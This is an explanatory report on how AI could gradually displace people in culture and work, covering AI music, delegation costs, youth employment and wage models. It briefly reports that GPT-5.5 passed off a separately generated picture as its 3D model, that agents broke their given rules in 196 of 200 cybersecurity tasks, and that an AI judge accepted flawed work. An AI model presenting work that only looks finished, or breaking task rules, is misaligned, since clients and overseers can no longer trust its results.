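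People usually rate something lower when they know that AI made it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, a study of Amazon reviews, summarises several experiments that show this. In one, 565 people rated identical paintings lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when the label said AI had made them. Across 13 other experiments with more than 3,000 people, disclosing AI use reduced trust even among those who already suspected it. *Know Your Author* (2026) suggests effort as a possible reason, since readers may value a story less if they think it took seconds to write.

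Suspicion alone can have a similar effect. In the poetry experiment, the gap in ratings between poems readers believed were written by humans and poems they believed were written by AI was about as large as the effect of telling readers who the author was. Amazon gives buyers no reliable way to check who wrote a book, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) notes that buyers can therefore suspect any title. A novelist who has never used AI may lose a sale because a reader guesses wrongly.

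It is less clear how much this penalty would affect what people buy. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but they could say so without spending any money. In the November 2026 Ipsos survey, 43% of streaming users said they would skip fully AI-generated music without listening, according to Music Week's *Deezer/Ipsos survey reveals 1 in 2 users now have AI music* (2026). Yet 61% said they would try it at least once out of curiosity.

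Deezer (2026) found that 74% of the streaming users it surveyed thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, but nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October had at least one such track. These are different groups, and one track in a library of hundreds is enough to count. Still, many listeners who would avoid AI music are probably hearing some of it. Deezer sells its detection technology to other companies, so it benefits from publicising the problem.

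### Why culture has needed people

So far creators have borne the losses, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that everyone else could lose something too. They define culture broadly, as beliefs, practices and values as well as art, and treat its parts as variants that compete to spread. A recipe, a song or a religion survives only if people keep repeating it. This has protected people, because a practice that helps its followers, such as a good method of settling disputes, tends to spread as the communities that use it do well, while one that ruins its followers tends to disappear when their community fails.

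These protections are imperfect, and harmful ideologies have often survived by offering their followers something in return. But an idea that destroyed all its followers had nobody left to spread it, which limited the damage. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove that limit by taking over every job that culture has needed people to do. AI systems can already write songs and essays and choose what to show people, and in future they may also be a large part of the audience. Ideas could then spread because AI systems find them easy to understand and pass on, regardless of their effect on people.

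Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and these texts became training data for later models. Some models from other companies now take on a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues consider the harm small. The case is mixed evidence for their argument, because Sydney spread at first through people who found it fascinating.

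Part of the argument would hold even if the audience stayed human. AI systems could test huge numbers of songs, stories or political slogans to find those that best exploit human weaknesses, as social media companies already do on a smaller scale. People have slowly learned to recognise spam, but they might not have time to adapt to content that changes faster. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that culture also shapes what people want. A society could come to enjoy whatever machines produce, and its satisfaction would then be poor evidence that people were still in control.

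### Who chooses what people hear

Music offers a partial test of how machine-made works affect cultural markets, because streaming services can count uploads and plays. AI already generates up to half of the new tracks on Deezer, so machines now do much of the production, though people still request the tracks and usually hope to earn money from them.

Algorithms were choosing much of what people hear long before AI could write a song, and they can promote a machine-made band as easily as a human one. In 2025 The Velvet Sundown, an AI project posing as a human band, gathered millions of streams within weeks. According to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026), its songs appeared in Discover Weekly, Spotify's personalised playlist, and in other people's playlists with hundreds of thousands of followers.

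The companies have since changed their rules to limit what their algorithms promote. Spotify now leaves artists with AI-generated identities out of its recommendations by default, and Deezer does the same with every track its detector identifies as AI-generated. Deezer's policy covered more than 42 million tracks between January 2025 and August 2026, according to its *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). When an AI song reached the top of Spotify's Swedish chart in January 2026, Sweden's national chart, Sverigetopplistan, removed it under a rule against predominantly AI-generated music.

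These rules make the low listening shares harder to interpret. Deezer attributes its 1–3% partly to keeping AI tracks out of recommendations, so the figure doesn't measure what people would hear if the algorithms treated all music alike. Spotify says listeners skipped or ignored the tracks it classed as spam or low-quality AI output. But it uses listeners' reactions to decide which tracks belong in that class, so the finding is partly circular.

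Somebody like Smith directs the bots to tracks he owns to collect money that human subscribers have paid, and without those subscribers there would be nothing to collect. The bots resemble the machine audience that Kulveit and colleagues predict, since they play AI tracks that nobody is listening to, but they have no taste of their own. AI has made this kind of fraud cheaper, but the fraud is little evidence of whether culture could carry on without people.

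Alexander's pictures are a better guide to what may come next. Without labels, people chose by taste and often picked AI pictures. A human painter could lose sales to AI while people still decide which pictures become popular, so creators' incomes may collapse well before people lose control of culture. Songs and pictures are also a mild test of the argument, because bad music has rarely caused a community to fail. The limit that Kulveit and colleagues describe matters more for ideologies and ways of living, which AI companions and advisers may influence more than generated songs do.

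The services' rules also depend on detecting AI tracks. Deezer says its detector misses about 2 in every 1,000, or about 180 a day at 90,000 uploads. The detector recognises traces that particular generators leave in the sound. Spotify expects detection to become harder as generators improve. It has given more than 300,000 musicians a badge confirming that a real person is behind the music, but a real person can also upload generated songs.

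## How AI agents take over tasks and then jobs

Outside the creative trades, most people's jobs consist of many tasks, so an employer who gives some of those tasks to an AI agent still has to decide what to do with the rest.

Suppose Hammer Co.'s bookkeeper works 40 hours a week. She spends 32 hours entering invoices and preparing reports, and the other eight phoning customers who pay late and investigating odd-looking bills. An agent takes over the invoices and reports. It now does 80% of her work, but Hammer Co. still needs her for the calls and the odd-looking bills. The company may cut her hours or give her other work.

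A firm with five such bookkeepers could instead keep only one, since its remaining work comes to 40 hours a week. In general, if AI does a share s of the work in an occupation, each person can handle 1/(1 − s) times as much, and the amount of work has to grow by that factor for everyone to stay employed. It would have to double if AI did half of the work and grow twentyfold if AI did 95%. If AI did all of it, no amount of growth would keep anyone employed. Cheaper work attracts more customers, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* that higher productivity can raise or lower employment in an occupation, depending on how strongly demand responds. An occupation may therefore grow while AI does a fifth of its tasks and shrink once AI does most of them.

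Until then, the tasks that AI can't do become a bottleneck. Once the invoices take no time, the bookkeeping department can work only as fast as its staff can phone late payers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI thinks that hard-to-automate tasks could slow its own AI research as they take up more of researchers' time, and that a shortage of computing power could too. Between January and August 2026, OpenAI's researchers gave agents more work at every stage of a project, but seldom had them do the high-level planning.

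A bottleneck that depends on people, such as coming up with research ideas, can also shrink. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes whom OpenAI staff credited for the ideas behind two models. Staff who worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in other areas, including safety monitoring, still credited people with all the ideas they named. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for much longer.

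Agents can also reduce the work in a job, even if nobody automates the job itself, when colleagues who used to ask for help turn to agents instead. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* describes employees without technical training who use Codex for data analysis and debugging outside their job descriptions. Traffic has fallen on the internal support channel where OpenAI's researchers used to ask colleagues for help. One team has stopped holding support sessions with human staff, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

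### When it pays to hand over a task

Whether a firm gains by giving a task to an agent depends on four quantities. Let h be the cost of having a person do the task, a the cost of the agent's attempt, r the cost of checking the result, and p the probability that the result is good enough to use. If it isn't, a person does the task after all. The average cost of trying the agent first is therefore

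a + r + (1 − p) × h.

The firm saves money if this comes to less than h, which simplifies to

p × h > a + r.

Suppose Hammer Co. would pay an employee $200 to write a page of its product catalogue, and an agent can draft one for $5. If checking the draft costs $40, the agent has to succeed at least 22.5% of the time for the firm to break even, since the total of $45 is 22.5% of $200. If the page is a safety instruction and an engineer has to test every step, which costs $150, the agent has to succeed 77.5% of the time. A free agent would lower these thresholds only to 20% and 75%, while halving the engineer's checking time would lower the second to 40%. For tasks like these, a firm gains much more from easier checking than from a cheaper agent.

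The formula ignores the work that a flawed draft can still save, which lowers the threshold, and the time someone spends explaining the task to the agent, which raises it. More seriously, it assumes that the checker notices every failure. Under that assumption, with a $40 check and an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, delegation saves an average of $115 a page. If the checker misses one bad page in ten, 2% of all pages go out with a mistake. If each mistake costs Hammer Co. $5,000 in returned hammers, the average saving drops to about $19 a page. At $10,000 a mistake, the company loses an average of about $81 per delegated page. Firms therefore have good reason to delegate product descriptions to agents well before safety instructions, even if the agents write both equally well.

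Having another AI check an agent's work could make checking cheap. The Center for AI Safety tried this with the Remote Labor Index, its test of agents on real freelance projects. It built an AI judge and tuned it until its verdicts on older models' work matched those of human evaluators. The judge then accepted 17.9% of the projects completed by a newer model, GPT-5.5, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. A client who relied on the judge would have accepted about 18 projects in 100, including at least 11 that human evaluators would have rejected. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and supply realistic pictures of it. Its model was crude, and it made the good-looking picture separately with an image generator. A checker has to open the 3D file in the right software to notice this, and AI agents are still relatively weak at using such software.

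Human checkers need time for similar reasons. OpenAI's researchers report that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). Checking also depends on the checker's experience. An experienced programmer may see in ten minutes that a piece of code will fail under heavy use, while a beginner may miss the problem. So the same agent can be worth using for a senior employee but not for a junior one.

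### How often agents succeed at paid work

Prices in the Remote Labor Index are close to those in the example. Scale AI, which developed the test with the Center for AI Safety, says the median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and pays $200. The full set has 240 projects in 23 fields, from architecture to game development, and totals more than 6,000 hours of work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The best agent succeeded on 15.8% of projects in July 2026, so for the client to break even on a $200 project, the agent and the checking together can cost no more than about $32. The Center for AI Safety allowed that agent up to $150 in computing costs per project. A client who gave it every project would almost certainly lose money, although newer agents will have improved on its success rate.

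It is hard to know in advance which projects an agent will do well, so a client can't easily give it only those. The time a project takes a person did not predict whether an agent would succeed. Agents finish some coding and digital art projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. Some failed attempts come close. When asked to redesign an engagement ring around a differently cut stone, the best agent produced a far better model than earlier agents had, but the prongs holding the stone were too crude for a professional to accept.

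AI models do much better on GDPval, a test that OpenAI introduced in September 2025, than on the freelance projects. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* explains that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks typical of 44 occupations, such as a report to a police chief on buying new rifles. Other experts then compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 6.3% of the freelance projects, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported in April 2026 that it did as well as the professional or better in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons.

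The two tests differ mainly in what the model has to find out and produce. In GDPval, the prompt and attached files contain everything the model needs, and the result is usually a document, spreadsheet or slides. The freelance projects often require the agent to make finished drawings, videos or 3D models in professional software. OpenAI has since written a second version of GDPval with longer assignments from consulting, finance and design. On that version, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

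In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test in which agents have to find the information they need themselves. The tasks cover eleven fields and have a default limit of eight hours. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the agent in the finance tasks works on a mock takeover of a snack company and has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files, as a junior employee would. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of all tasks at an average cost of $51, that Gemini 4 Carbon completed 10.9% at $16, and that no model completed any legal tasks.

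If a specialist would charge $800 for such a task, Claude Opus 5.5 would be worth using only if somebody could check its work for less than $45. The limit for Gemini 4 Carbon is about $71, despite its lower success rate. In the cybersecurity tasks, agents broke at least one of the rules they were given in 196 of 200 attempts, so a careful check would have to cover how the agent worked as well as what it produced. The scores may be somewhat too low, because safety filters held back some models in three of the fields, and the startups that wrote the tasks sell training data to AI companies and so benefit from showing where models fail.

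Such tests use tasks chosen for the purpose, whereas OpenAI's figures come from work its researchers needed done. The figures vary widely by kind of task. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 agents finished 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours without help, up from 13% in March, compared with 46% of tasks half as long. The table gives estimated success rates for several kinds of work, from OpenAI and TechRadar. Its last column applies the condition above to a task that would cost $200 if a person did it.

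| Kind of task | Agents' success rate | Most that agent and checking can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | $158 |
| Communication | 69% | $138 |
| Analysis | 58% | $116 |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | $86 |
| Launching training runs | 35% | $70 |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% | $50 |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, Infobae reports, which could explain some of the rise in the success rate since March. Someone who learns that an agent is good at watching training runs will give it more of them, and the success rate will go up even if the agent stays the same. People who trust an agent also tend to give it harder work, which can lower the success rate.

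The researchers value the agents highly. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest model to working with a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024. When asked what share of their team's staff they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median respondent said 40%. The question was hypothetical, so this figure may overstate how many colleagues they would actually give up, and OpenAI has continued hiring for some kinds of research. Documented work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, partly because of new staff.

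### What has happened to employment

American payroll records do not show large job losses across the economy, even if agents can do half of some researchers' shorter tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues analysed anonymous records of between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month from ADP, the country's largest payroll company, and sorted occupations into five equal groups by their exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group. They cite three earlier studies, by other researchers and by one of their own team, that also found no widespread decline in exposed jobs.

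Young workers have done much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen about 11% since 2022 in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others. The shortfall was 15% in data up to July 2025, so the gap is still widening. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

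Individual occupations follow the same pattern. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly update for October 2026, employment had fallen sharply since late 2022 among software developers aged 22 to 25 and slightly among those a few years older, while it had grown among the rest. Employment had also fallen among customer service representatives under 31 and grown among older ones. People expect customer service to be one of the first places where AI replaces staff, as it has at Salesforce, but the growth among older representatives is a reason not to generalise from one company. The figures cover only American payrolls, so they leave out call centres abroad that serve American customers.

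Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on conversations with its model Claude to study how people use AI in each occupation. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand over whole tasks. It did not fall where users mostly work through tasks with the model, and in those occupations employment of workers over 40 tended to rise. The Malaysian records of job losses gave a similar result. This fits the idea that substitution eliminates jobs and augmentation mostly doesn't, though Claude's users may not represent everyone who uses AI at work.

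One proposed explanation for why beginners lose out is that AI is good at the kind of knowledge found in textbooks and manuals, which is most of what a graduate brings to a first job. Experienced staff also know things that nobody has written down, such as which customer's complaints to take seriously. The need to check an agent's work would also favor experienced staff, since someone who can quickly tell good output from bad gains more from using an agent.

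The paper describes these patterns as early indicators and does not claim that AI caused them. The strongest reason to doubt that AI is the cause is education. Young people's employment fell by about 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to about nine points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to eight, and a true gap of zero can no longer be ruled out. A weak job market for graduates, whatever its cause, could therefore explain much of the gap. But graduates may equally be struggling because AI now does what they learned at university, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect being measured.

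The timing of the declines is mixed evidence that AI caused them. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT, but by November 2022 the exposed ones had returned to roughly their earlier relative position. The gap has kept growing since then, long after interest rates peaked. The Stanford lab says that in a February 2026 version of the study, using the broadest set of controls, the declines became statistically significant only in 2024, and that earlier declines probably had other causes.

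The sample includes only firms that used ADP throughout the period, so it leaves out companies that started or closed during it. It also overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs. The gap is smaller in national surveys. A poor job market for young people in general may explain part of the decline. In the past year, employment of women aged 22 to 25 fell by 3.6% even in the least exposed fifth of occupations, where language models can do little of the work. If AI is the cause, young women have more at stake, because 44% of the women in the sample work in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 32% of the men.

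### Hiring freezes and layoffs

Young people's employment has lagged in occupations highly exposed to AI mostly because employers hired fewer of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers have left or lost their jobs less often since 2022, and that this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. Hiring fell further in the highly exposed occupations.

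A firm can quickly shrink its youngest group of staff by hiring fewer people, without laying anyone off. For example, a firm might employ 100 people aged 22 to 25, spread evenly across the four ages. About 25 of them turn 26 each year and leave the group even if nobody quits. If the firm usually hires 25 young people a year but now hires only 15, the group falls to 90 after one year. The number of staff aged 41 to 49 barely changes, because most people who enter that group already worked at the firm at 40. Any general slowdown in hiring will therefore show up first among the young, whether or not AI is the cause.

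Sceptics have another explanation for the gap, since American firms of all kinds have both hired and dismissed fewer people since 2022. This slowdown could hit exposed occupations hardest because many require a degree, so more of their workers look for a first job at 22 or later. The researchers reply that the gap also appears in jobs that need no degree and, with a smaller sample, among workers aged 18 to 21. Their data support a change specific to exposed jobs, but can't separate employers who are waiting to see what AI will do from those who already use it to do the work.

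Layoffs attract far more attention. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. That is a small number in a country where ADP alone handles pay for more than 26 million workers. The count may be too high, because executives may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, because a company that stops advertising junior jobs has no cuts to report. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a study from California that found signs of higher layoff rates among graduates in jobs exposed to AI.

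The difference matters for gradual displacement because a hiring freeze leaves nobody with an obvious grievance. When Block cut nearly half its staff, thousands of people knew what they had lost and who was responsible. A graduate who gets no reply to 80 applications cannot tell whether an agent is doing the job, the firm had a bad year or someone else was better. Existing employees may even welcome a freeze that spares them. Displacement through hiring could therefore go a long way before it provokes much opposition, though only about as fast as people retire and change jobs.

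### Physical work

None of the tests above covers physical work. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that people can deliver online, GDPval covers mainly jobs done at a computer, and the exposure scores are based on what language models can do. Nursing aides and warehouse staff are relatively safe by these scores, and payroll data are consistent with this so far. The Stanford lab finds that employment of home health aides has grown most among the youngest, and that stock clerks' employment has little to do with their age. But the result for stock clerks is weak evidence about robots, since a warehouse robot would replace a 50-year-old as easily as a 23-year-old.

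The condition for handing over a task also applies to robots, but the machine's price matters much more. Suppose Hammer Co. pays a warehouse worker $40,000 a year. A robot costs $100,000 and lasts five years, which is $20,000 a year. Upkeep adds $8,000 and supervision $4,000, for a total of $32,000 a year, so the robot has to do at least 80% of the worker's job to be worth buying. If the robot's price halved, 55% would be enough. In the catalogue example, making the software free changed the threshold by only 2.5 percentage points. A robot's mistakes are also harder to undo than a bad draft, because they can injure someone, for example if it drops a patient.

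Robots would also spread more slowly than software agents. A company can start a thousand copies of an agent in an afternoon, but somebody has to build, deliver and install every robot, and often rearrange the building around it. AI can still take over the paperwork in a physical job sooner, such as the aide's visit reports or the warehouse's stock records. The visits themselves would then be the bottleneck, so the aide would have more time for patients, or the agency would need fewer aides if it had no more patients to visit.

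For now, many young people find jobs in physical and other less exposed work. In 2022, the two most exposed groups of occupations employed about 57% of the 22-to-25-year-olds in the ADP sample. The decline in those groups alone would have cut the age group's employment by about 6%, but growth in the other occupations offset most of that loss, so the total fell by only 1.9%. If robots could do the physical jobs cheaply, young people who can't find office work would lose much of that alternative.

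## What happens to wages when AI can do most work

How many people AI displaces is a separate question from how much everyone else earns. A bookkeeper can keep her job at half the pay, while a plumber may earn more because AI has made his customers richer. Economists have built several models of an economy in which AI can do most or all work, and in most of them wages rise for a while. Owners of machines and computing then receive a growing part of national income, and the labour share, the part paid for work, shrinks.

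### Why wages can rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how wages could change on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can do. They divide all work into small tasks and assume that the economy needs every kind, so a surplus of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another. Hammer Co., for example, gains little from a second robot forge if nobody has time to collect payments. People can do any task in the model, while machines can do only the automated ones.

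At first automation raises wages, because workers move to the tasks that still need them and output per worker grows. But each further step squeezes the same number of workers into fewer tasks, so an extra worker adds less. Eventually people are as plentiful in their remaining tasks as machines are in the automated ones. An extra worker is then worth exactly as much as an extra machine, and no firm will pay her more than the machine costs to hire. This happens when the automated share of tasks reaches

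Φ = (K/L) / (1 + K/L),

where L is the number of workers and K the number of machines, counting as one machine whatever does the work of one person. With ten machines per worker, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

The table applies Korinek and Suh's wage formula to one of their examples, in which there are ten machines per worker and tasks substitute very poorly for one another. A value of 1 equals the wage, or the output per worker, in an economy without automation.

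| Share of tasks automated | Wage | Output per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 80% | 6.6 | 7.3 | 91% |
| 83% | 6.7 | 8.6 | 78% |
| 87% | 4.4 | 10.4 | 43% |
| 90% | 1.6 | 11.0 | 14% |
| 91% | 1.0 | 11.0 | 9% |

Wages rise until automation reaches about 83%, then fall by 85%, even though 9% of tasks still need people at the end. Looking only at the first 80% would make automation seem very good for workers.

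The threshold moves if the economy keeps adding machines. With 100 machines per worker it would be about 99%. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation, which pulls them down once it has gone far enough, and investment, which pushes them up. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the race, all starting from a labour share of 66%:

- If AI automates 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finishes, output grows by about 2% a year and wages nearly keep pace.
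- If AI automates everything within 20 years, wages grow slightly at first and collapse before the 20 years are up.
- If it takes five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- If AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but a long tail of hard ones remains, wages collapse and then recover. By about the ninth year there are enough machines to make people scarce again.

These outcomes differ mainly because some assume a limit to how complex human tasks can be and others don't. Nobody can yet check whether there is one. If there is, machines eventually reach it. Korinek and Suh think there may be a limit, because the brain can do only a finite amount of computation. Even then, people could keep a long tail of tasks that laws or customs reserve for them. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the tasks that machines can't do weak links. Computers can invert a matrix very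 quickly, for example, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. He expects growth to speed up only once AI has automated the vast majority of these links. If he is right, wages could also keep rising for longer than AI's progress on individual tasks would suggest.

Korinek and Suh also consider what happens if AI automates research. Better technology then makes machines, and workers who do the same jobs, more productive, so wages can grow again after the collapse. Fixed resources such as land and minerals hold wages down, because they limit how many machines are worth building. If a tenth of income goes to the owners of such resources, wages in the simulation peak after about ten years and then fall, even though some tasks always need people. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to operate but do not combine them in one model.

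Workers with different skills would reach the threshold at different times. In a version with unequal skills, the shrinking group of workers who can still do the hardest tasks earns more and more, while everyone else's pay falls to the price of having a machine do the work. The largest losses go to workers who invested heavily in training, once AI matches their skills.

### The cost of computing as a ceiling on pay

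Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, examines what happens once AI can do all valuable work, given enough computing power. His main result is that no wage can stay above the cost of the computing that would replace the worker. If a translator charges $30 an hour and a machine can do an hour of her work equally well for $2, clients will stop paying $30 and the wage for that work will fall towards $2.

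Checking the machine's work raises the ceiling on human wages for now. If checking costs $10 per hour of machine work and the machine succeeds 80% of the time, handing over a task breaks even at a human wage of $15 an hour. The ceiling drops to $2 only once clients trust the machine enough to use its work unchecked.

In the long run, a worker's wage is at most the value of the computing needed to replace her in whichever of her tasks takes the most computing. Suppose a translator can also look after small children, and a machine would need $15 of computing and electricity an hour to do that, but less to translate. Her wage then tends towards $15 an hour.

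In Restrepo's model, wages stay above zero as computing gets cheaper, because AI needs some minimum amount of computing to do each kind of work and computing always has other uses. A person who does an hour of work frees some computing to produce something else, and her wage is the value of that extra output.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, without which the economy cannot keep growing, from supplementary work, such as arts and crafts, hospitality and customer support, which can stay at the same level without holding growth back. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, possibly alongside people. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because it isn't worth the computing power needed to automate it. Fortune (2026) summarised this point by saying that most of what people do for a living isn't important enough to replace. This protects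 jobs better than pay, because firms would automate supplementary work too if its wages rose above the cost of the computing power.

Since wages have a ceiling and computing keeps growing, labour's share of income tends to zero. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, or roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ for everyone alive. He puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹ and the long-run physical potential at up to 10⁵⁴. On these figures, people still had ten thousand to ten million times more computing capacity than machines, so labour's share could take a long time to approach zero. It would fall sooner if AI could do a job with much less computing than a brain uses.

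How abruptly wages change depends on what holds automation back. If computing power is scarce, firms automate a task only when it becomes worthwhile, so workers move to their other tasks gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful but the AI methods are missing, firms adopt each new method as soon as it is developed. A group of workers suddenly loses its scarcity premium when AI can do its last protected task, while groups that still have protected tasks earn large temporary premiums.

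### Comparative advantage

An old argument in economics suggests that people will always have something to sell. David Ricardo showed in the early nineteenth century that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, as long as each concentrates on the goods it gives up least to make. The same reasoning applies to a person and an AI data centre. Suppose the data centre can produce either 100 hammer designs or 200 customer letters in an hour, while a person can produce one design or ten letters. The data centre is 100 times better at designs but only 20 times better at letters, so the person should write letters and buy designs.

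She can make one design an hour herself. If she instead spends that hour producing ten letters and sells them at the data centre's own cost of 20 cents each, she earns $2, which buys five designs at 40 cents each, so trade makes her five times better off. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin compare this to people trading with ants. Ants are weak, but if they could do something useful, they would free up our time for other things.

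The $2 is also the most she can earn, because above that price it would be cheaper to have the data centre write the letters. The wage that Ricardo's argument presents as a gain is therefore also Restrepo's ceiling. Optimists expect that ceiling to be high. If an hour of the data centre's time were worth $400 because it was being used to cure diseases, a person who saved a twentieth of that hour would earn $20. This works only while computing stays scarce relative to its uses. Restrepo assumes that computing grows without limit, and in his model the output from one more unit of it settles at a constant.

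AI would not necessarily leave whole fields to humans, though some people read Ricardo as predicting this. Restrepo points out that the prediction doesn't follow when one trading partner is much larger than the other. People could not write all the letters a fast-growing economy needs, so AI would write some too, and its costs would set the price.

### Why a positive wage may not be a living wage

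Comparative advantage ensures that a person's work is worth more than nothing, but not that she can live on what it earns. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year at $2 an hour earns $4,000. That might be enough if machines also made food, clothes and housing very cheap, but food and housing require land and energy, which the AI economy also uses. Suppose a field earns $1,000 a year as a farm, and a data centre operator would pay $10,000 a year to cover it with solar panels. A family that wants to grow food there now has to match the $10,000. The family would be worse off even if its wage had risen slightly.

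Horses could still pull carts after engines arrived, so by Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage they still had something to trade, but their labour was no longer worth the cost of their feed. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, writes that the United States had 25 million working horses a century ago and now has fewer than seven million horses, almost none of them working. Unlike horses, people can own land and shares and can vote, so the comparison is a fair warning only for those who have nothing but their work to sell.

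Restrepo argues that workers as a group cannot end up earning less than they would in an economy that uses no computing at all. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce and earn what they did before, so if they choose to work in the AI economy instead, it must pay at least as much. Wages can still fall far from a peak. In the table above, for example, they fall by 85% and end exactly where they would be without machines.

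He acknowledges that the argument breaks down if production needs other scarce resources, since the zone would have to compete with AI firms to buy land and energy. He adds that AI would probably help to expand the supply of both. Even if it didn't, he argues, the total income from labour and land would rise, and people own the land as well as their labour. This helps a family that owns its farm, but a tenant would earn a lower wage and pay a higher rent.

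### How a boom can leave later generations poorer

Korinek and Suh assume a household that plans for an endless future, as if parents saved for distant descendants. In *Robots Are Us*, Kotlikoff, Seth Benzell, Guillermo Lagarda and Jeffrey Sachs assume instead that each generation cares only about itself. People work when young, save for retirement and spend everything before they die. In this model, better software first raises output and wages sharply, but wages later fall, and people can end up worse off in the long run than if the software had never improved.

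In his essay, Kotlikoff explains the mechanism with two jobs. Young people can write code or become priests, who stand for all services that only people provide, while firms produce goods with code and physical capital. A breakthrough then makes code last longer. Suppose firms use 100 programs that each last a year, so programmers write 100 a year. After the breakthrough, programs last four years, and firms want 200 of them because they are a better buy. Building up the stock takes extra work at first, so wages rise and priests retrain as programmers. Once firms have their 200 programs, only a quarter wear out each year, so they need 50 new ones a year, half as many as before the breakthrough. Young programmers are then competing with what Kotlikoff calls "dead coders", whose programs are still in use.

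The drop in wages then leaves young people with less to save, and their savings pay for the next generation's buildings and machines. Retirees, who own the old capital, spend it. If physical capital shrinks enough, the economy produces less than before, even though its code is better.

This result depends heavily on its assumptions. If parents left the gains to their children, the children could invest even with low wages. Kotlikoff considers such generosity rare and points to the debts that older generations leave behind, but some families do pass on large fortunes, and their heirs might keep investing. People in the model also can't invent new kinds of work. Kotlikoff defends this by arguing that AI already develops some new products and that few people ever could. His example of lasting code is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, but the rules of chess don't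 change. An accounting program needs new code whenever tax law changes, although AI may now write that too.

Kotlikoff reports that journals repeatedly rejected the paper as too conjectural in the decade after he and his co-authors wrote it. In a related paper, *Robots*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) found that more productive robots are more likely to harm young workers and later generations when people save little and when buyers readily switch from human-made to robot-made goods. In some versions of their model, small productivity gains do harm, while large ones leave everyone better off in the long run. Redistribution between generations can ensure that all of them gain.

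### Services that people want from people

Wages could rise above Restrepo's ceiling if, for some services, buyers would not accept a machine at any price. Suppose workers now receive $55 of every $100 of income, and AI makes the economy ten times richer. If people then spent a tenth of their $1,000 on services from other people, workers would receive $100, nearly twice as much as before, although the labour share would have fallen from 55% to 10%. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs", with priests, judges and lawmakers as examples, and find that wages keep growing if there are enough of these jobs, even when machines could do everything.

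Restrepo doubts that many buyers would refuse AI services. He asks who would still insist on a human therapist if an AI one knew the patient perfectly, never tired and could be consulted at any hour. In his model, more computing can always make up for a missing human touch, so that touch only raises the limit on what people can earn for a service. Korinek and Suh describe two ways in which jobs reserved for humans could disappear. Human judges might become hard to defend if AI judges were demonstrably fairer, and robots could become so lifelike that customers no longer noticed the difference.

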